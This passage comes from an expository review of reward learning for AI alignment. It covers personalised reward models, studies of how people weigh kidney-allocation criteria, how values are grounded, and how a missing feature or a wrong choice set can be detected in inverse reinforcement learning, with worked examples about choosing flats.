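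Another weakness is that a weight fitted to three comparisons looks as definite as one fitted to three hundred. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) address this in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. Their method, VRF, represents each user by a normal distribution in a space of possible preferences. A small network turns each of the user's comparisons into a normal distribution. VRF multiplies these together, so more informative comparisons have more influence, and users who have made more comparisons get a narrower distribution. Each shared feature also has a distribution in this space, and a user's weights are higher for features whose distributions are closer to hers. During training, VRF discounts comparisons on which a user's preferred features disagree. Once the network has processed a new user's comparisons,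 placing her in the space takes 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that fit her weights step by step.

### A learned list is still a list

Barreto and colleagues write that their method can adapt to a person whose preferences the training data do not reflect. This is true only if those preferences can be expressed as a new combination of the shared features, which are frozen.

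Values that were rare among the raters are the most likely to be missing. The network can learn only a limited number of features, and training favours those that explain the most judgements. Barreto and colleagues limit the number deliberately, because with too many features the method would turn into a separate reward model for each rater and learn little that carries over to new people. If three raters in a thousand need step-free access, a feature for it improves the fit very little. When a wheelchair user arrives later, the system will express her judgements through features that other people needed, however many flats she judges.

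Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes keeping an AI system up to date with changing values by regularly recruiting new people and fitting their weights on the original, frozen features. The resulting reward models then vote on the system's answers. Freedman tests the idea on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, whose values are weights on six moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity. The fitted reward functions ranked 86 to 91 per cent of answer pairs in the same order as the true reward functions. But the simulation used the same six concerns in every century, so the simulated people could not come to value anything outside that list.

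Freedman also proves a bound on how far the voters' values can lag behind the population's. If the voters come from the last ω rounds of recruitment and values drift by at most δ per round, out-of-date voters contribute at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the error. Other terms in the bound account for errors in the fitted weights and chance in who gets recruited. The proof represents each person by the weights on the frozen features that best approximate her true reward function, so a new concern that those features can't express would not count as error, however many people came to share it.

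### Gains with simulated people

Barreto and colleagues tested their model on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of chatbot answers, with 60,829 training examples. They replaced the human judges with simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties, such as an answer's length or number of adverbs. The model learned its own features without being given these properties. Given 10 choices from each of 500 new simulated users, it predicted their other choices correctly about 70 per cent of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two language models from 2024, did no better than chance when given the same 10 choices in their prompts.

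As a comparison, Barreto and colleagues also trained an ordinary pooled reward model and refitted only its last layer to each new user. The refitted model did no better than the original, which suggests that a network trained without regard to who is judging may not keep the information that distinguishes one judge from another.

The new users in this test were new combinations of the same 13 likes and dislikes, so it could not show what happens to someone with a rare value. In a second test, the "users" were existing reward models, 8 for UltraFeedback and 10 for another dataset, PersonalLLM. Barreto and colleagues left out examples on which nearly all of these models agreed. After 50 choices from a held-out reward model, their method matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. Neither test used judgements from individual people, and they suspected that the advantage would be larger with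 individuals, since each of these reward models already averages over many people.

Lee and colleagues included data from real people. In PRISM, 1,500 people in 75 countries judged chatbot answers, and in TL;DR, people judged summaries. They also used PersonalLLM, where reward models again stand in for people. Each figure below is the percentage of choices predicted correctly, averaged over people seen in training and new people. VPL and PAL are two earlier personalised methods.

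| Reward model | PersonalLLM, most diverse setting | TL;DR, 150 training comparisons per person | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled model | 90.4 | 60.9 | 60.1 |
| VPL | 86.6 | 57.7 | 59.2 |
| PAL | 89.0 | 61.2 | 60.8 |
| LoRe | 89.0 | 61.7 | 60.0 |
| VRF | 95.3 | 62.9 | 61.8 |

VRF did best on every dataset, but its lead over the pooled model was 4.9 points with simulated preferences and only 2.0 and 1.7 with real ones. The other personalised methods often did no better than the pooled model, even on PersonalLLM. PReF, another low-rank method, was right 94.4 per cent of the time on PersonalLLM for people it had trained on but only 81.1 per cent for new people.

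It is also unclear how much of VRF's gain on PRISM comes from individual weights. When Lee and colleagues replaced VRF's training loss with the ordinary logit loss and kept everything else the same, accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2 per cent, below the pooled model. A more direct check would be to train a personalised model, give everyone the average weights and see whether its predictions get worse.

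### A null result with real people

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, built a low-rank model that makes this check easy. It splits each person's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal deviation, and both can be negative. They applied it to PRISM and to Community Alignment, a large collection of judgements from five countries, using the internal numbers of an existing reward model as input.

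Eldagla and colleagues tested 200 people from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each. The existing reward model predicted 64 per cent of held-out choices, and the new model about 67 per cent. Setting every personal deviation from the shared weights to zero changed accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points, well within the noise, so the whole improvement came from the shared weights. Personal weights also didn't help among the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons, or when the researchers removed the penalty that keeps the deviations small. For 60 new people, personal weights fitted to five comparisons made predictions 1.2 points worse than the shared weights did, and with more comparisons the two only became equally accurate. On PRISM, where people had a median of 15 held-out comparisons, a person's fitted weights predicted her choices no better than someone else's did.

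A method that can't detect individual differences would give the same result, so Eldagla and colleagues tested theirs on data with differences they had added. In a simulation of 60 people with sharply different tastes, a person's own weights predicted their choices 40 points better than another person's weights did. The researchers also took the real answers in PRISM, removed any existing preference along one direction, and added an artificial preference that was opposite for two groups, as in the town divided over central locations. Shared weights then predicted 57 per cent of choices, and personal weights predicted 88 per cent. PRISM therefore has enough data per person for the method to detect a strong division of this kind.

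But the planted preferences were strong. Eldagla and colleagues say that their controls do not rule out preferences that are weaker or take another form, and that the null result concerns what this model can recover from these data, not whether individual preferences exist. They used two datasets and one underlying reward model. Even with simulated people, the method matched about half of them to someone else's tastes. The underlying network may be partly why, because it was trained on everyone's judgements pooled together and Eldagla and colleagues did not retrain it. Barreto and colleagues' refitted last layer failed under similar conditions, while VRF, which retrains the whole network, achieved its small gain on PRISM.

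The same study casts doubt on some earlier claims. LoRe's published code gave the reward model the preferred answer as plain text and the rejected one as a programming-language list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred answer from the punctuation. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both answers alike, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 98 per cent to about 59, no better than the reward model it started from. They report that the LoRe team, in private correspondence, attributed the inflated published figures to this bug. Lee and colleagues' comparison, in which LoRe only equals the pooled model on PRISM, also casts doubt on the published figures.

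*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for personalisation, looks at first like evidence on this question. It uses 2,830 questions, each from a different user and with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash, a language model, wrote one answer that met these wishes and one that avoided them. The best reward model picked the right answer 75.94 per cent of the time in its best subject area. Models fine-tuned with personalised methods scored between 48.8 and 67.6 per cent.

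These scores have little bearing on individual weights. There is only one question per user, so nobody can fit weights to a person's repeated choices, and Ma and colleagues did not test LoRe or a reward-feature model. In the main test the general reward models received no information about the user, so the top score reflects how far personal wishes overlap with what most people like. Gemini-3-Flash got that score, and it had also written the answers. Human raters also found the rejected answers somewhat less helpful in general, at 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 against 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones. A more useful finding is that adding a user's past questions to the prompt made the reward models worse, while giving them the user's actual list of wishes made them almost perfect. They could apply a personal criterion when it was stated, but could not work it out from the user's history.

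For chatbot answers, individual weights clearly help when researchers build in the differences between people, but the gains with real people have so far ranged from nothing to two percentage points. Personal weights could still matter a great deal for a few people, since a group like the wheelchair users would barely change the average gain.

### When one person's weights change

Even one person may not have a single set of weights, so the pooling problem can also arise when an observer combines one person's choices from different times. Suppose Ben gave the commute a weight of 2 while he worked in an office and 0 while he worked from home. An observer who combined equal numbers of choices from the two periods would see him take the shorter commute 69 per cent of the time and infer a weight of 0.80, which is wrong for both periods.

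Forsey-Smerek and colleagues study this with robots. Someone may want a robot arm to keep away from a stove when it is hot but not care when it is cold. They argue that her preference for safety hasn't changed, only how much distance from the stove matters to it. They therefore keep her weights constant and let the situation adjust each feature before the weights apply:

R(s) = w₁φ′₁(φ₁(s), s) + … + wₖφ′ₖ(φₖ(s), s)

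Here, s is the full state of the scene, φ₁ might be the distance from the stove, and φ′₁ is the calibrated feature, which should give every distance the same value when the stove is off. Weights that depend on the situation could describe the same behaviour, but calibrated features can be reused for a new task or a person with different priorities, so the robot has to learn only new weights.

To learn a calibrated feature, the robot shows a person two scenes and asks in which one it respects that feature better, or whether the two are equal. In three simulated robot-arm tasks, reward functions built on calibrated features were up to 15 per cent more accurate than the best alternative when the robot had only 5 or 10 ordinary preference comparisons to learn from. The advantage was smaller when the situation affected all three features of a task. The method sometimes failed to learn that a feature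 no longer mattered at all, as when the stove was off. It also needs the recorded scene to include the relevant circumstance, so a robot with no reading of the stove's temperature would face another missing feature.

Twelve people then taught a simulated robot how a utensil's sharpness and a stove's heat should affect the distance it keeps. After only 25 questions, they rated the calibrated features as closer to their own preferences than the original ones, and the ratings levelled off between 50 and 100 questions. These ratings were their own opinions of what the robot had learned, since there was no true answer to compare it with. They also disagreed with one another about the distance between a sharp utensil and a person. Six described much the same pattern, and the other six described five variations on it.

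## When people differ in what counts and in what it means

Giving each person individual weights still leaves two problems. People may care about things not on the shared list, and they may disagree about what a listed value such as fairness means. Both problems arise when people decide who should get a donated kidney.

### What people consider when allocating a kidney

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public recruited online. Each participant imagined sitting on a hospital committee that sets the rules for allocating kidneys. The interviewers first asked which facts about a patient should count and which should not. They then showed three pairs of patients and asked who should get the only available kidney, and why. The profiles gave six features: the years of life the patient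 would gain, number of dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list, and past serious crimes.

The first pair set two features that the participant had called relevant against each other. The other two pairs were the same for everyone, and 14 of the 20 participants chose patient A in one and 12 in the other.

Many participants wanted to favour patients with dependents, while others thought this unfair to people without children. They also disagreed about whether a violent criminal record should count. Individual weights can represent these disagreements, since a feature can have zero weight for anyone who thinks it irrelevant.

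Participants also raised considerations that the profiles left out. Two thought dependents mattered only if they were young. Two counted obesity if the patient was responsible for it, and others were wary of counting it when poverty or a genetic condition might be the cause. Some wanted to know whether a patient with a past addiction had had treatment. A survey that recorded only choices between such profiles could not show how much weight participants gave these concerns, however many pairs it included.

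Half of the participants applied thresholds or transformed a feature in some other non-linear way. Three of them cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Suppose such a person gives a weight of 2 to having any dependents, and an observer fits a logit model to the number of dependents. If the observer sees equal numbers of choices between patients with 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 2 dependents, the fitted weight is about 0.91 per dependent. The model then predicts that she will favour a patient with two dependents over a patient with one 71 per cent of the time, although she is indifferent. A yes-or-no feature for having dependents would solve the problem and, as with the flats of three sizes, it can be computed from an attribute already recorded.

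Participants also differed in how they combined the features. Some ranked the features and moved to the next one only when the patients were close on the one above. Others ignored small differences, or gave each patient points and added them up. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a weighted sum of independent features poorly describes much of this reasoning. When they showed participants five descriptions of how people decide, many said assigning weights to features was closest to their own method, but they could say only which weights were larger.

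A weighted sum can account for some of this reasoning even when it appears not to. One participant said he put more weight on waiting time when the patients were similar in other respects. Keswani and colleagues take this to mean that one feature's importance depends on the others, but a logit model with fixed weights would produce the same pattern. If the patients are otherwise equal, a waiting-time advantage that adds 1 to a patient's score raises that patient's chance of being chosen from 50 to 73 per cent. If the patient is already ahead by 3, the same advantage raises it only from 95 to 98 per cent. A model of someone who counts dependents only when the patient is young, however, does need an extra feature that combines age and dependents.

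The interviews can't show how common these habits are. Twenty people took part, each judged only three pairs, and the reasons people give may differ from the real reasons for their choices. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge this and say that better models would need to be tested on many more choices from each person.

### Answers that change from day to day

The two pairs that every participant saw came from an earlier study of whether people give the same answer twice. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge 60 pairs of kidney patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features in a different order. They ran the study twice and analysed only the people who answered at least half of the questions, 19 in the first run and 52 in the second.

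In the larger study, people were at least 99 per cent consistent on the three repeated pairs in which nearly everyone favoured the same patient. On the three controversial pairs, 12 to 14 per cent of answers went against the participant's own more frequent choice. The paper's summary gives a range of about 10 to 18 per cent for both studies. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

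Inconsistent answers do not prove that people's values changed. Under a logit model, someone whose weights never change but who scores one patient 1.9 higher than the other will choose that patient only 87 per cent of the time. As this model predicts, Boerstler and colleagues found that people were less consistent when the patients' fitted scores were close. Inconsistent answers also took longer on average, so haste is unlikely to explain them.

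To look for changes in the weights themselves, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all 5.76 million possible pairs. With logit models, predictions from two sessions of the same person matched on 82.7 per cent of pairs on average. Predictions for different people matched on 77.7 per cent, although those models used data from all of each person's sessions, which should have made them more precise. As a benchmark, the researchers simulated participants who applied one strict rule without error, and predictions from their sessions matched on 89.3 per cent. Real people were less consistent than this, but so would be someone with fixed weights who sometimes chose at random, so the comparison can't separate changing weights from noisy choices.

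In the interviews, four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while discussing it. One first said that working hours should not count, then began to use them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. Six participants were unsure of their judgements, and some said that more information about the patients might change their answer.

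When choosing what to ask next, it matters whether a person's weights change or their choices are merely noisy. In active learning, an algorithm picks each new question by estimating how informative the answer will be. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) compared two such algorithms with random questioning on simulated people in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. When the weights were fixed and only the answers were noisy, the better algorithm still learned faster than random questioning. When each simulated person drew new weights for every question, neither algorithm had much advantage unless the variation was small. With ten features and weights that changed once, after 20 or 30 questions, the algorithms often did no better than random questioning, and sometimes did worse, because they still relied on answers given before the change.

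The same simulations tested what happens when people use features that the algorithms lack. Accuracy fell as the number of missing features rose, and the advantage of active learning shrank. One of the algorithms selects pairs that its current model scores as nearly equal, which may explain part of the loss. When the listed features nearly balance, an unlisted one can easily decide the answer, and the algorithm will attribute that answer to the listed features.

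### The same word for different things

People in the kidney interviews often used the same feature for different reasons. Some took a long wait as a sign that the patient urgently needed a kidney, some took it as a measure of how long the patient had suffered, and some thought it fair to put whoever had waited longest first. These readings can favour different patients. For example, someone who is close to death but joined the list last month has a stronger claim based on urgency than on time waited.

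The problem is greater when the listed item is itself a value. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that fairness can mean a balance of give and take in one context and an equal division of work in another. Suppose Ana and Ben belong to a tenants' association that is dividing up its chores. Plan P gives everyone the same hours, and plan Q gives more hours to those who have had the most help from the others. Both Ana and Ben give fairness a weight of 2 and care about nothing else here, but Ana thinks only P is fair and Ben thinks only Q is. Under the logit model, Ana picks P 88 per cent of the time and Ben 12 per cent.

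An observer who measures fairness by equal hours will infer a weight of 2 for Ana and −2 for Ben, as though Ben preferred unfair arrangements. If the observer's method rules out negative weights, Ben will get a weight of 0 and seem not to care about fairness. Fitting his weight separately does not help, because he and Ana disagree about what is fair, and the model can represent only a disagreement about how much fairness matters.

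More choices between plans would not reveal the mistake, because a person who opposes equality and one who wants contributions to match benefits could make the same choice every time. The observer has to ask Ben separately which plan he thinks is fairer.

### Learning what each value means

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) address this separate question in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. They start with a fixed set of value labels and learn a grounding for each. In one of their simulated worlds, firefighters have two values: professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving lives above all else. The system learns one reward function per label, so each action gets a list of rewards, called a reward vector, instead of a single number. A person's value system is a set of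 non-negative weights on those rewards that add up to 1. The overall reward is the usual weighted sum, except that the method learns what each named value measures.

The system shows people pairs of recorded runs. For each pair, a person judges which run better realises each value and which is better overall. Neural networks learn the groundings from the judgements about single values, using a logit model. The algorithm also sorts people into groups by their overall judgements, much as a latent-class model does, while updating the groundings. It prioritises accurate groundings so that it does not distort the meaning of a value to explain someone's overall preferences. While learning a policy for each group, it also collects judgements on runs that its own policies produce, since a reward function fitted only to old recordings may fail on new behaviour.

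Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that everyone shares the same groundings and that only the weights differ between groups. They argue that people in one society often nearly agree on what a value means, as in medicine. They also need a common grounding to compare people. If fairness meant something different to each person, a weight of 0.7 for one and 0.3 for another would not show who cared more about the same thing.

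An example in their companion paper shows why the scale of a grounding matters. A short route through a city centre scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, while a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. A traveller who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets totals of −5.6 and −5.4, so prefers the motorway. Dividing both sustainability scores by four keeps the routes in the same order on sustainability, but with the same weights the totals become −4.1 and −4.5, and the traveller prefers the city route. A grounding can therefore rank every route correctly on each value and still give the wrong answer when a person trades one value against another. For this reason, the companion paper's method learns groundings from judgements of how much better one route is, not just which is better.

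Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the group method on simulated people in two worlds, with ten runs in each. The last two columns give the average percentage of new comparisons that the learned model ranked as the simulated people did:

| Simulated world | True value systems | Groups found | Overall judgements | Judgements about single values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters, two values | 5 | 4 or 5 | 96.8% | 96.7% professionalism, 95.1% proximity |
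| Driving, three values | 14 | 4 to 6 | 90.8% | 88.6% achievement, 88.3% safety, 74.8% comfort |

The method found six groups or fewer where there were 14 value systems, partly by design, because it favours a small number of clearly different groups. It still reproduced overall judgements slightly better than an existing method that used more groups. The weak result for comfort is more worrying, because a weight on comfort means little if the learned version of comfort is wrong about a quarter of the comparisons.

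These experiments could not test whether a common grounding is a reasonable assumption, because all the simulated people in each world had the same grounding. If half the tenants' association agreed with Ana about fairness and half with Ben, any shared grounding would be wrong for half of them whenever they compared plans P and Q. Answers to the separate questions would at least reveal the conflict, which choices alone would not. But the result for comfort shows that a shared grounding can fit badly even when everyone agrees, so to detect disagreement an observer would have to check whether people give different answers about the same pair.

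The obvious next step is to give each person a separate grounding, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues list as future work. This would require many more questions, and it would make the weights harder to interpret because overall choices depend only on each weight multiplied by its value's score. Someone who weights fairness at 2 and sees a fairness gap of 1 between two plans will choose just like someone who weights it at 1 and sees a gap of 2.

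### When people picture the situation differently

Two people can also agree about what matters and what it means but represent the situation differently. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Ho and colleagues (2023) argue that a learner has to work out which concepts a person is using before it can infer what the person values, or it will attribute the person's behaviour to the wrong values.

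Standard IRL assumes that the person plans in the task as the learner represents it. Rane and colleagues instead infer the reward function R together with the person's own representation of the task, c:

P(R, c | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R, c) · P(R) · P(c)

Suppose Cara is also looking for a flat and wants a short commute. Some flats are close to her office by a footpath across a park, but she thinks of the park as something to go around. In three pairs of flats, she turns down the one that is closer by the footpath and takes the one that is closer by road. In three other pairs, the footpath makes no difference, and she takes the flat with the shorter commute. To keep the sums simple, suppose the observer considers only two commute weights, 1 and −1, and thinks they are equally likely at first.

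If the observer assumes that Cara has the footpath in mind, her first three choices suggest that she likes long commutes and her last three suggest the opposite. They cancel out, so the probability that she wants a short commute stays at 50 per cent. If the observer instead starts with a 50 per cent chance that she ignores the footpath, the probability that she wants a short commute rises to 95 per cent. The probability that she both wants a short commute and ignores the footpath, a combination that explains all six choices, is then about 91 per cent.

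After only the first three choices, the observer who considers both representations would still see a 50 per cent chance that Cara wanted a long commute. She would be equally likely to make those choices if she wanted a short commute and ignored the path, or if she wanted a long commute and knew about it. The observer who assumes that she knows about the path would be 95 per cent sure that she wanted a long commute.

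Rane and colleagues also ran an experiment in which human participants took an agent's concepts into account when interpreting its intentional actions, in line with the joint model. This supports the model as an account of how people understand one another, but it does not show that a machine can discover a concept it lacks. The joint formula needs a set of candidate representations, and if Cara's is not in that set, the learner faces the missing-feature problem again, this time with a missing representation.

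### What a single score leaves out

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a scalar reward, which gives each outcome a single number, can't express incommensurable values or commitments over time unless someone designs the features carefully. This objection would apply even if everyone agreed on the list of features, its meaning and the situation.

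Values are incommensurable when no common scale measures them, so one option may be neither better than another nor exactly as good. Suppose patient A would gain 10 years of life and has one dependent, while patient B would gain 20 years and has none. A committee member can't rank them, so a scalar reward has to give them equal scores. Now suppose A would gain 11 years instead. This is clearly better than 10, so A's score must rise above B's. Yet the committee member may still be unable to rank them.

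The problem remains in a logit model, which treats her choices as random. If the extra year is worth 0.1, the model predicts that she will choose the improved A over B 52.5 per cent of the time. It also predicts a rate of only 52.5 per cent for choosing the improved A over the original A, although she would have no reason to hesitate over that choice.

A reward vector can represent her position if it keeps years and dependents separate. Suppose she thinks a dependent counts for between 5 and 15 extra years of life, and prefers one patient to another only if that patient ranks higher at every rate in that range. The original A ranks above B if a dependent is worth more than 10 years, and the improved A ranks above B if a dependent is worth more than 9. Both thresholds fall within her range, so she has no preference between B and either version of A. She still prefers the improved A to the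 original, because it ranks higher at every rate.

Keeping a vector is not enough if the system then turns it back into a single number. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do this by assuming that each person's value system is a weighted sum with fixed, non-negative weights. Their method can represent a society whose groups trade values off differently, but not a person whose own trade-offs are unsettled. It also can't represent someone who treats a value as a constraint that no gain elsewhere can outweigh, as some of the kidney participants may have treated fairness.

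A range of rates also leaves the committee to decide who gets the only kidney. It could discuss the case further, hold a lottery or follow a rule such as the length of the wait, but the vector does not determine which. One interviewee chose the patient with a dependent because ten more years might see a child through to adulthood, then added, "But I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Her unease could mean that the values were incommensurable, or only that the decision was close and a life was at stake. A dataset that records only her choice can't distinguish the two.

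Adding features can let a reward function account for many commitments. Suppose Ana has promised her brother that she will live near him for a year. If the reward depends only on her flat's rent, commute and distance from family, moving away after six months gets the same score whether or not she made the promise. The value-learning method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues has this limitation by default because it scores a sequence of steps by adding up their rewards, and the reward for one step can't depend on an earlier promise unless the description of the current situation includes it. A feature for a promise still in force would let the reward penalise breaking it.

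The designer would have to know that promises matter, decide what counts as breaking one, and add the feature before the list is fixed. If Ana's brother moves abroad, or tells her not to worry about it, a feature that records only the original promise will give the wrong answer. People who are still working out what they value, like the interviewees who changed their minds as they explained themselves, may not yet have a settled reward function for any list to express.

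## Noticing a missing feature and teaching it

Someone has to suspect that a feature is missing before anyone can add it. Haug and colleagues' greedy algorithm for choosing the next feature avoids this problem because its teacher already knows what the learner can't see. A learner without such a teacher, such as one watching Ana choose flats, can check how well its best explanation fits what the person does, and treat a poor fit as a warning that a feature may be missing.

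### When no set of weights fits

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, turn this check into a calculation. Their choice model has a parameter β for how closely a person's behaviour follows the listed features:

P(behaviour | w, β) = exp(β · w·φ(behaviour)) / [sum of exp(β · w·φ(b)) over every alternative b]

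If β is 0, the listed features have no influence on what the person does, and if β is very large, she always does whatever scores highest under the weights. Most methods fix β in advance, but here the robot learns it together with the weights, using the same kind of update as in Bayesian IRL.

To keep β separate from the size of the weights, the robot considers only weight vectors of length 1. If the most probable β is below a threshold for every such vector, the robot concludes that its features can't explain the behaviour. It can then stop and ask what the person wants, or ignore her input and keep the weights it had.

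Bobu and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm that carries a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's list had three features: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. The robot inferred the right weights and the highest available β from a computer-generated demonstration that kept the cup as close to the table as possible. When a person demonstrated the same thing less precisely, the robot still inferred the right weights, but with a lower β. The third demonstration was a perfect example of keeping the cup away from the person's body, but distance from the body was not on the list. The resulting probability was spread across all the weights, mostly at the lowest values of β.

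The full calculation is too slow to run while someone is pushing on the arm. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) had introduced the method for such physical corrections in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, and the 2020 paper gives a shortcut that is fast enough. The robot works out whether the push was an efficient way to change the listed features:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount, k is the number of independent directions in which she can push, and λ is how much the robot assumes she minds the effort. Suppose she can push down or sideways, λ is 1, and the only listed feature is the cup's height, which depends on the downward part of the push. If she pushes 3 down and 1 sideways, β̂ is 2 / (2 × (10 − 9)) = 1. If she pushes 1 down and 3 sideways, with the same total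 force, β̂ is 2 / (2 × (10 − 1)) = 0.11, because a downward push of 1 would have changed the height by the same amount. The lower value suggests that most of her effort went into something other than the cup's height.

The robot converts β̂ into a probability that its features explain the correction. The researchers calibrated this step using pushes from people they had told what to correct. The robot then updates its weights as usual if the probability is near 1, less if it is lower, and hardly at all if it is near 0.

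In one example, the person wanted the cup upright and the robot's only feature was distance from the table. A robot with a fixed β put weight on that distance and moved erratically up and down. The robot that estimated β kept its weights mostly unchanged. Neither robot learned to keep the cup upright, because the feature list did not include the cup's angle.

### What a good fit can hide

Ana's choices show where this method fails. With commute as the only feature, a weight vector of length 1 is either 1 or −1, so β is the size of the weight that the observer inferred in each town. For Ana, β is 0.45 where her family lives in no particular direction, 0.68 where they live across town from the office, and 2.03 where they live near it. For Ben, β is 1.00 in every town.

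With a threshold of 0.5, the observer would notice a problem only in the first of these towns. In the second, it would accept that Ana likes commuting. Where her family lives near the office, it would be twice as confident about Ana as about Ben, even though the list covers everything Ben cares about. Any threshold high enough to catch that mistake would also wrongly flag Ben. So β falls when a missing feature makes behaviour look random, but it can rise when the missing feature usually favours the same choices as a listed one.

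In the across-town case, the observer could discover the mistake by asking Ana whether she would prefer a shorter commute with everything else equal. She would say yes, which contradicts a weight of −0.68. The same question would not help in the town with a weight of 2.03, because that weight has the right sign.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise in the person's input. They expect this to happen more often with richer sets of reward functions, since some function in the set will usually explain any single input. The robot would then need many varied inputs before it could tell that no single function explains them all. A missing feature may therefore be harder to detect with a large neural network than with a short list of features, even when both lack the same information.

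### Other causes of a poor fit

A low β doesn't prove that a feature is missing. In the town where Ana's family lives in no particular direction, she takes the shorter commute 61 per cent of the time. Someone with Ben's tastes could produce the same figure for at least three other reasons. He might choose more erratically than the observer assumes. The flat with the shorter commute might already have been taken in 16 per cent of the pairs, without the observer knowing. Or he might take the first flat in 52 per cent of the pairs without comparing the two.

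Two further observations would help to separate these causes. The observer could make sure that both flats were available, or show the same pair again with the order reversed:

| Cause | Takes the shorter commute | Takes it when both flats are certainly available | Picks the same flat again with the order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's family is missing from the list | 61% | 61% | 76% |
| Ben chooses more erratically | 61% | 61% | 52% |
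| Some flats had already gone | 61% | 73% | 67% |
| Ben often takes the first flat | 61% | 61% | 39% |

The last column is based on the assumptions that people choose afresh each time and that a flat that becomes unavailable stays unavailable. Ana repeats her choices most often because her reasons, which the observer can't see, stay the same. The observer would need at least a hundred repeated pairs to reliably distinguish her 76 per cent from the 67 per cent in the third row. Even then, her consistency would show only that something besides the commute matters to her.

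Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when a robot is wrong about a person's options, or choice set. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy packaging. A cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The mistake comes from the denominator of the choice formula, which adds up the alternatives the robot thinks she rejected.

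If a person chooses something the robot thought impossible, the robot can tell that it was wrong about the options, so Freedman and colleagues examined cases where the choice looks possible. They simulated people who picked the best available route across a grid with lava in it, and compared a robot that knew the available routes with one that had the wrong set. They ran this comparison 24 times for each of five kinds of error. The median loss was 0 for every kind, so the typical error did no harm.

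The average loss depended on the kind of error. It was close to zero when the best route was on both the person's list and the robot's. When the robot's list contained everything on the person's list plus a better route that the person couldn't take, the average loss was 0.23. When the lists overlapped only partly and the best route was on the robot's list alone, the average was 2.06 and the worst case was 24.7. In that case, the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list, so the robot learns the opposite of what she wants.

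The same thing can happen with flats. Suppose Ben can afford only two flats, with commutes of 60 and 70 minutes, and takes the one with the shorter commute. An observer who thinks he chose between commutes of 20, 40 and 60 minutes will think he took the longest. A negative weight on short commutes explains this perfectly, so β would be high and the observer would get no warning of the mistake.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming too many options, because this makes the most harmful kind of error less likely. This approach would not have helped with the peanuts, where the robot's mistake was including among the options a packet the shopper hadn't noticed. They also suggest that a robot could check an implausible set of options with the person, but they did not test this.

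Different choice sets can also make people with the same values look different. Suppose two people with Ben's tastes use different letting agents. The first agent's listings are up to date, but in half of the second agent's pairs, the flat with the shorter commute has already gone. The observer, who doesn't know this, will infer a commute weight of 1.00 for the first person and −0.55 for the second. Giving each person individual weights would preserve the mistake. To correct it, the observer has to find out which flats were available to each of them.

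The remaining possibility is that the choice model is wrong. Freedman and colleagues cite a 2017 essay by Steinhardt and Evans, *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which argues that models of human behaviour will probably always be somewhat wrong. People may be risk-averse or impatient, for example. If Ben takes a flat with a long commute because the first month is free, a model that assumes he weighs every month equally may conclude that he hardly minds commuting. The observer could test this by moving the free month to the end of the lease. If Ben's choice changes, impatience was part of the reason. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out mathematically how far behaviour can depart from the standard choice models before the inferred reward function becomes wrong.

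Adding a feature is not always the right response to a poor fit. A feature for the order of the flats would improve predictions about someone who tends to take the first one. But a letting service that then treated the first flat as better would be acting on a habit the person may not endorse.

### Teaching a feature by moving away from it

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) propose that when a robot's feature list seems incomplete, the robot should ask a person to teach it the missing feature alone, rather than ask for more demonstrations of the whole task. The person gives the robot a feature trace, a movement from a place where the feature is strong to a place where it is weak. To teach a robot not to carry coffee over a laptop, she holds its arm above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this in several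 directions and from different heights.

A neural network then learns to give every state of the scene a value between 0 and 1. Earlier states in a trace should have higher values than later ones. To allow for imperfect movements, the network uses the two-option logit formula, with the feature in place of the reward.

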